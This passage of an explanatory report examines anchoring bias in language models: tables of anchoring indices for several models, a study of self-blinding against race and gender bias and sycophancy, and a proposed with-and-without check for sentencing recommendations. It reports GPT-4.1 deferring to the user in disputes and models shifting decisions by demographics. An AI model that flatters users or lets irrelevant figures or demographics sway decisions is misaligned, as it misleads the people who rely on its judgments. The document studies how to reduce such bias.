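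Selectivity is 0 for a model that ignores both sources and also for one that copies both, so it has to be read alongside the two indices. A remedy that works should bring the index for random numbers close to 0. It should leave the index for the reliable source unchanged, unless the model already knows the answer.

| Configuration | Random, one answer | Random, five estimates | Reliable, one answer | Reliable, five estimates | Selectivity, one answer | Selectivity, five estimates |
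|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.60 | −1.32 | 0.26 |

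(Selectivity can differ slightly from the difference between the columns because of rounding and missing answers.)

With single answers, five of the six configurations already had an average index near 0 for random numbers, so the remedy had little anchoring to reduce. Even without it, the answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved almost halfway when the number came from the reliable source and hardly at all when it was random.

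Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for random numbers and rose from −0.37 to 0.60 for the reliable source. A good remedy would produce both changes, but the fall could be noise, since its 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 1.99 to a rise of 0.77. The 0.95 is also weaker evidence of copying than it seemed earlier. Its interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.2, and a model that simply copied numbers would have had an index near 1 for the reliable source too, so Qwen3-8B's single answers may just have been erratic.

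For gpt-oss-120b, five estimates were followed by a higher index for random numbers, but that change is just as uncertain (−0.79 to 1.10).

Jhang registered the hypotheses in advance. Screening removed configurations that could already give too many of the answers or would have needed more questions, which left only three anchoring tests. None gave a significant result. Only one of the three tested the remedy itself, making several estimates, on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model's index for random numbers changed by −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.05). The study gives no good reason to expect that several estimates will help, though it does not prove that they never do.

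Asking for five estimates instead of one also had side effects. In another part of the study, Jhang told the models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was. The correct answer is 100 percent. gpt-oss-120b fell short by an average of 7.2 points with a single answer and 17.9 points with five estimates. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved with five estimates, from 24.9 to 20.7 points short.

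In a later experiment, Jhang had four models, including Qwen3-8B, calculate probabilities from base rates and test results. Their average error was 5.1 points with a single answer, 10.5 with weighted estimates and 0.8 when they worked through the arithmetic. Working step by step therefore helps when a problem has a method that leads to the answer. There is no such method for choosing a criminal sentence or pricing a painting, which may be why the same advice did so little in Lou and Sun's test.

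Jhang also tried changing the answer scale. In a pilot with four problems per condition, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's answers after high and low irrelevant anchors was 3.3 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 13. But in a larger test, in which four models solved probability problems, scales ending at 13 or 15 increased the models' average error by 7 to 12 points.

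### Keeping the figure out of the prompt

Removing a number from a model's input prevents the model from anchoring on it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) provides the best evidence that withholding information differs from telling a model to ignore it, but it covers race, gender and deference to the user, not numerical anchors.

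The study's 65 scenarios each required a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario was run with eight combinations of race and gender and once with neither. Each answer was measured by the logarithm of the odds of a "yes", so a difference of 0.69 means that the odds double. The table shows how far, on average, the answers were from those the model gave without race or gender.

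| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The original text plus a redacted version to answer from | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. But the instructions reduced some average differences between groups, so measuring only those differences would have missed the damage to individual decisions.

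Christian and Mazor then gave the models the answer of a *blinded copy*, a separate call to the same model with race and gender removed from the prompt. The models mostly adopted this answer, which brought them closer to the blinded answers than they had been with no instruction. In a second test, the user was one side of a dispute, and the blinded copy's prompt left out which side. GPT-4.1 still showed some deference to the user, following the copy in 83 percent of cases when the copy favoured the user and in 76 percent when it did not.

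In the T-shirt experiment, Claude adopted a suggested price far more often when the suggestion came after its own answer than when it was in the first prompt. If software withholds a figure until the model has answered, it would therefore be safer to save that answer unrevised and show the figure to the person making the decision, not to the model in the same conversation.

### A proposed check for one sentencing case

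Withholding a figure permanently can remove useful information. A less drastic option is to run the same case through the model with and without the figure, and send the case to a person if the answers differ too much. Nobody appears to have tested this check on sentencing.

Suppose a prosecutor demands 60 months for a burglary. The software prepares two versions of the file, identical except that one omits every mention of the demand. It runs each version 40 times in separate calls with the same settings.

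| | Without the demand | With the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sentence | 36 months | 45 months |
| Standard deviation | 6 months | 8.8 months |
| Answers of exactly 60 months | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

The means differ by 9 months. The standard error of this difference is

√(6²/40 + 8.8²/40) ≈ 1.7 months

so the 95 percent interval is about 9 ± 3.3, or 5.7 to 12.3 months.

The court should decide in advance how large a difference matters, for example 3 months. If the whole interval lies above 3 or below −3, a person reviews the case. If the whole interval lies between −3 and 3, the difference in means does not trigger a review. In any other case, the software runs both versions again with a larger number of calls, also fixed in advance. Here the whole interval is above 3, so the case goes to a reviewer. Statistical significance alone would be a poor trigger, because enough runs can make a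 trivial shift significant. For example, the dice moved Jev's implied sentence by only about nine days, but that shift was significant.

The means can also obscure how the model responds. Suppose the other 30 answers in the second column were all 40 months. Most runs would then have moved only slightly, while a quarter would have copied the prosecutor's demand. If a lawyer or judge asked the model only once, the defendant would have a one in four chance of a recommendation 24 months above the average without the demand. The court could therefore add a second trigger, such as a rise of more than 10 percentage points in the share of answers that match the demand exactly.

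The reviewer should first read the case and the answers the model gave without seeing the demand, and then read the demand and the prosecutor's reasons for it. If the reasons point to a fact the model overlooked, such as an earlier conviction, a longer sentence may be justified. If the only new information is the number 60, the reviewer has less reason to accept the increase.

This check needs 80 calls instead of one, and halving the width of the interval would take four times as many. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that even a single extra call to a blinded copy adds cost and delay. Someone must also check that the demand is gone, because the defence's closing argument might call "five years" excessive, which would leave the anchor in place. In Christian and Mazor's experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote some of its own redacted prompts, and 18 to 33 percent of them still contained gendered pronouns.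 For Qwen2.5-7B the figure was 65 to 78 percent.

The main limit is that a difference between the two versions is not necessarily an error, because a prosecutor's demand, a listing price or a referral note may be relevant evidence. It would help to add a version of the file that attributes the 60 months to a random-number generator, as in Jhang's test. If the mean is 44 months with the random number and 45 with the prosecutor's demand, the model is responding almost entirely to the number itself, so nearly all of the 9-month shift is an error. If the mean is 37 months with the random number, 8 of the 9 months depend on who made the demand.

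Whether 8 months is too much depends on how informative prosecutors' demands are, which the check cannot measure. Hospitals could compare referral notes with final diagnoses, and appraisers could use past sales, but a court would have to decide for itself how much weight a prosecutor's demand deserves.
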